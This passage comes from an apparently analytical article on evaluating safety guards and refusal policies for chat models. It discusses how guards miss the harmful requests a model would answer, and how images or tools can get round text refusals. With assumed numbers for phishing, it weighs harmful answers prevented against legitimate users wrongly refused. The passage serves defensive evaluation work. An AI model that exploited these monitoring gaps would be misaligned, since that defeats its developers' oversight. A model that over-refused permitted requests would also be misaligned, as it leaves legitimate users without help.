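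The comparison between two levels and five isn't quite fair. The two-level guards trained only on examples where all three existing guards agreed, which excluded borderline cases. Some of the ten-point gain may come from training on those cases rather than from the extra levels. Training a two-level guard on the same borderline examples would have separated the two effects. An F1 score also doesn't show how many legitimate users a guard would block, since two guards with the same score can make different mixes of errors.

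The labels for harm categories are less reliable. On examples that weren't clearly safe, the largest guard chose the right one of 15 categories 77% of the time, and one of its most common mistakes was to label fraud as a violation of personal property. The taxonomy puts counterfeit money under fraud and forged passports under personal property, so a developer who used these labels to count counterfeiting requests would get a poor estimate.

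### When another layer adds little

A guard's overall detection rate is a poor measure of how much protection it adds to a chat model. Suppose a chat model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and a guard flags 80 of the 100. If the guard is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the model would answer it, two of the ten get through. But if the guard flags 85% of the requests the model would refuse and only 35% of those the model would answer, it still flags 80 in total, and six or seven get through. The guard blocks the same harmless requests by mistake in both cases.

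The safety-monitor study suggests that the second case is the realistic one. Training a new guard on the verdicts of old ones may preserve the problem. If all three guards behind SafeAtlas-VL miss a politely worded request for help with fraud, the new guard learns that the request is clearly safe. Developers should therefore choose a guard by testing it, category by category, on the requests their own chat model answers.

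Account-level monitoring uses information that isn't available to a guard that checks one exchange at a time. A single request for a bank-style email may look like staff training, but requests from one account for 300 versions covering 40 banks don't. Monitoring can also connect partial answers that a user collected over several days.

Monitoring usually detects misuse after the model has already given the first harmful answers. A suspended user can open a new account, and a single email may be enough for a theft. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep and examine users' conversations, and a mistaken suspension harms a legitimate user more than a mistaken refusal. It therefore seems best suited to phishing, where repetition is part of the crime, and least useful for arson, where a single answer could be enough. Verifying users, as Anthropic plans to do for security researchers, gives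 the developer information that is not in the request or the account history.

### A worked example for phishing

Suppose a model receives 1,000 legitimate requests related to phishing and 10 harmful ones. The developer can choose between a strict policy, which refuses most requests for realistic emails, and a lenient one, which refuses only requests with clear signs of theft. All the numbers in the table are assumed.

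| | Strict policy | Lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmful answers given | 1 | 4 |
| Legitimate users refused | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Share of all refusals that were correct | 4% | 23% |

The strict policy prevents three more harmful answers and turns away 180 more legitimate users, or 60 for each harmful answer prevented. It is worth choosing only if one harmful answer does more than 60 times as much damage as one mistaken refusal. That is possible, because a thief can send a good phishing email to thousands of people. But the thief can also write the email without the model or get it from another one, in which case the refusal prevents little harm.

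The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. With 100 harmful requests instead of 10 and the same refusal rates, the strict policy would prevent 30 more harmful answers, with six legitimate users refused for each one prevented. The result also depends on who sends the harmful requests. If all 10 come from one persistent thief, he still gets an email under the strict policy, so refusing the other nine requests has little benefit.

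Safe completion could reduce the number of legitimate users left without help for each harmful answer prevented. Suppose that 150 of the 200 legitimate users whom the strict policy refuses could make do with an email from an invented company and a page that explains the exercise. If the model gave them that, only 50 would leave without useful help, 30 more than under the lenient policy. Each harmful answer prevented would then leave 10 more legitimate users without help, rather than 60, provided that thieves couldn't easily turn the training material into a real attack. That assumption is doubtful for phishing, and the developer should test it.

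### What to check at each release

Weak categories changed between versions of both Gemma and Claude, so a developer has to repeat the test for every release. *MSTS* (2025), a test set for models that read images, comes close to what is needed because its prompts are simple and explicit and its taxonomy has 40 subcategories. A useful check would report results separately for arson, phishing, counterfeiting, conventional weapons and weapons of mass harm, and include a well-covered category such as hate speech for comparison.

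For each row, the developer should record:

- the number of prompts, their severity ratings and the number of tries per prompt
- full compliance, safe completions and refusals as separate counts, because a safe completion is neither a failure nor a refusal
- results for direct, indirect and adversarial wording, including at least some whole conversations
- results for text alone, for the same text with a blank image, and for images that carry part of the request, since attaching even an empty picture can change the refusal rate
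- the share of harmless requests on the same subject that the model refused
- results with and without the guard, and how many of the model's harmful answers the guard caught
- the judge's error rate in that category, from a sample that people have checked
- a 95% interval for each rate, and the change since the last release.

If the product can also generate images, point at objects or use tools, each of those abilities needs its own test, because a model that refuses a request in text may still fulfill it through one of them.

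With 80 harmful and 80 harmless prompts in each of six rows, one pass in plain text takes 960 exchanges, which are easy to automate. People still have to write the prompts, rate their severity and check the judge. The developer should keep some prompts unchanged between releases to measure progress, and write new ones each time in case the model has been trained to fit the old ones. Before the test, it should also decide how large a gap, or how large a rise in refusals of harmless requests, would delay the release.
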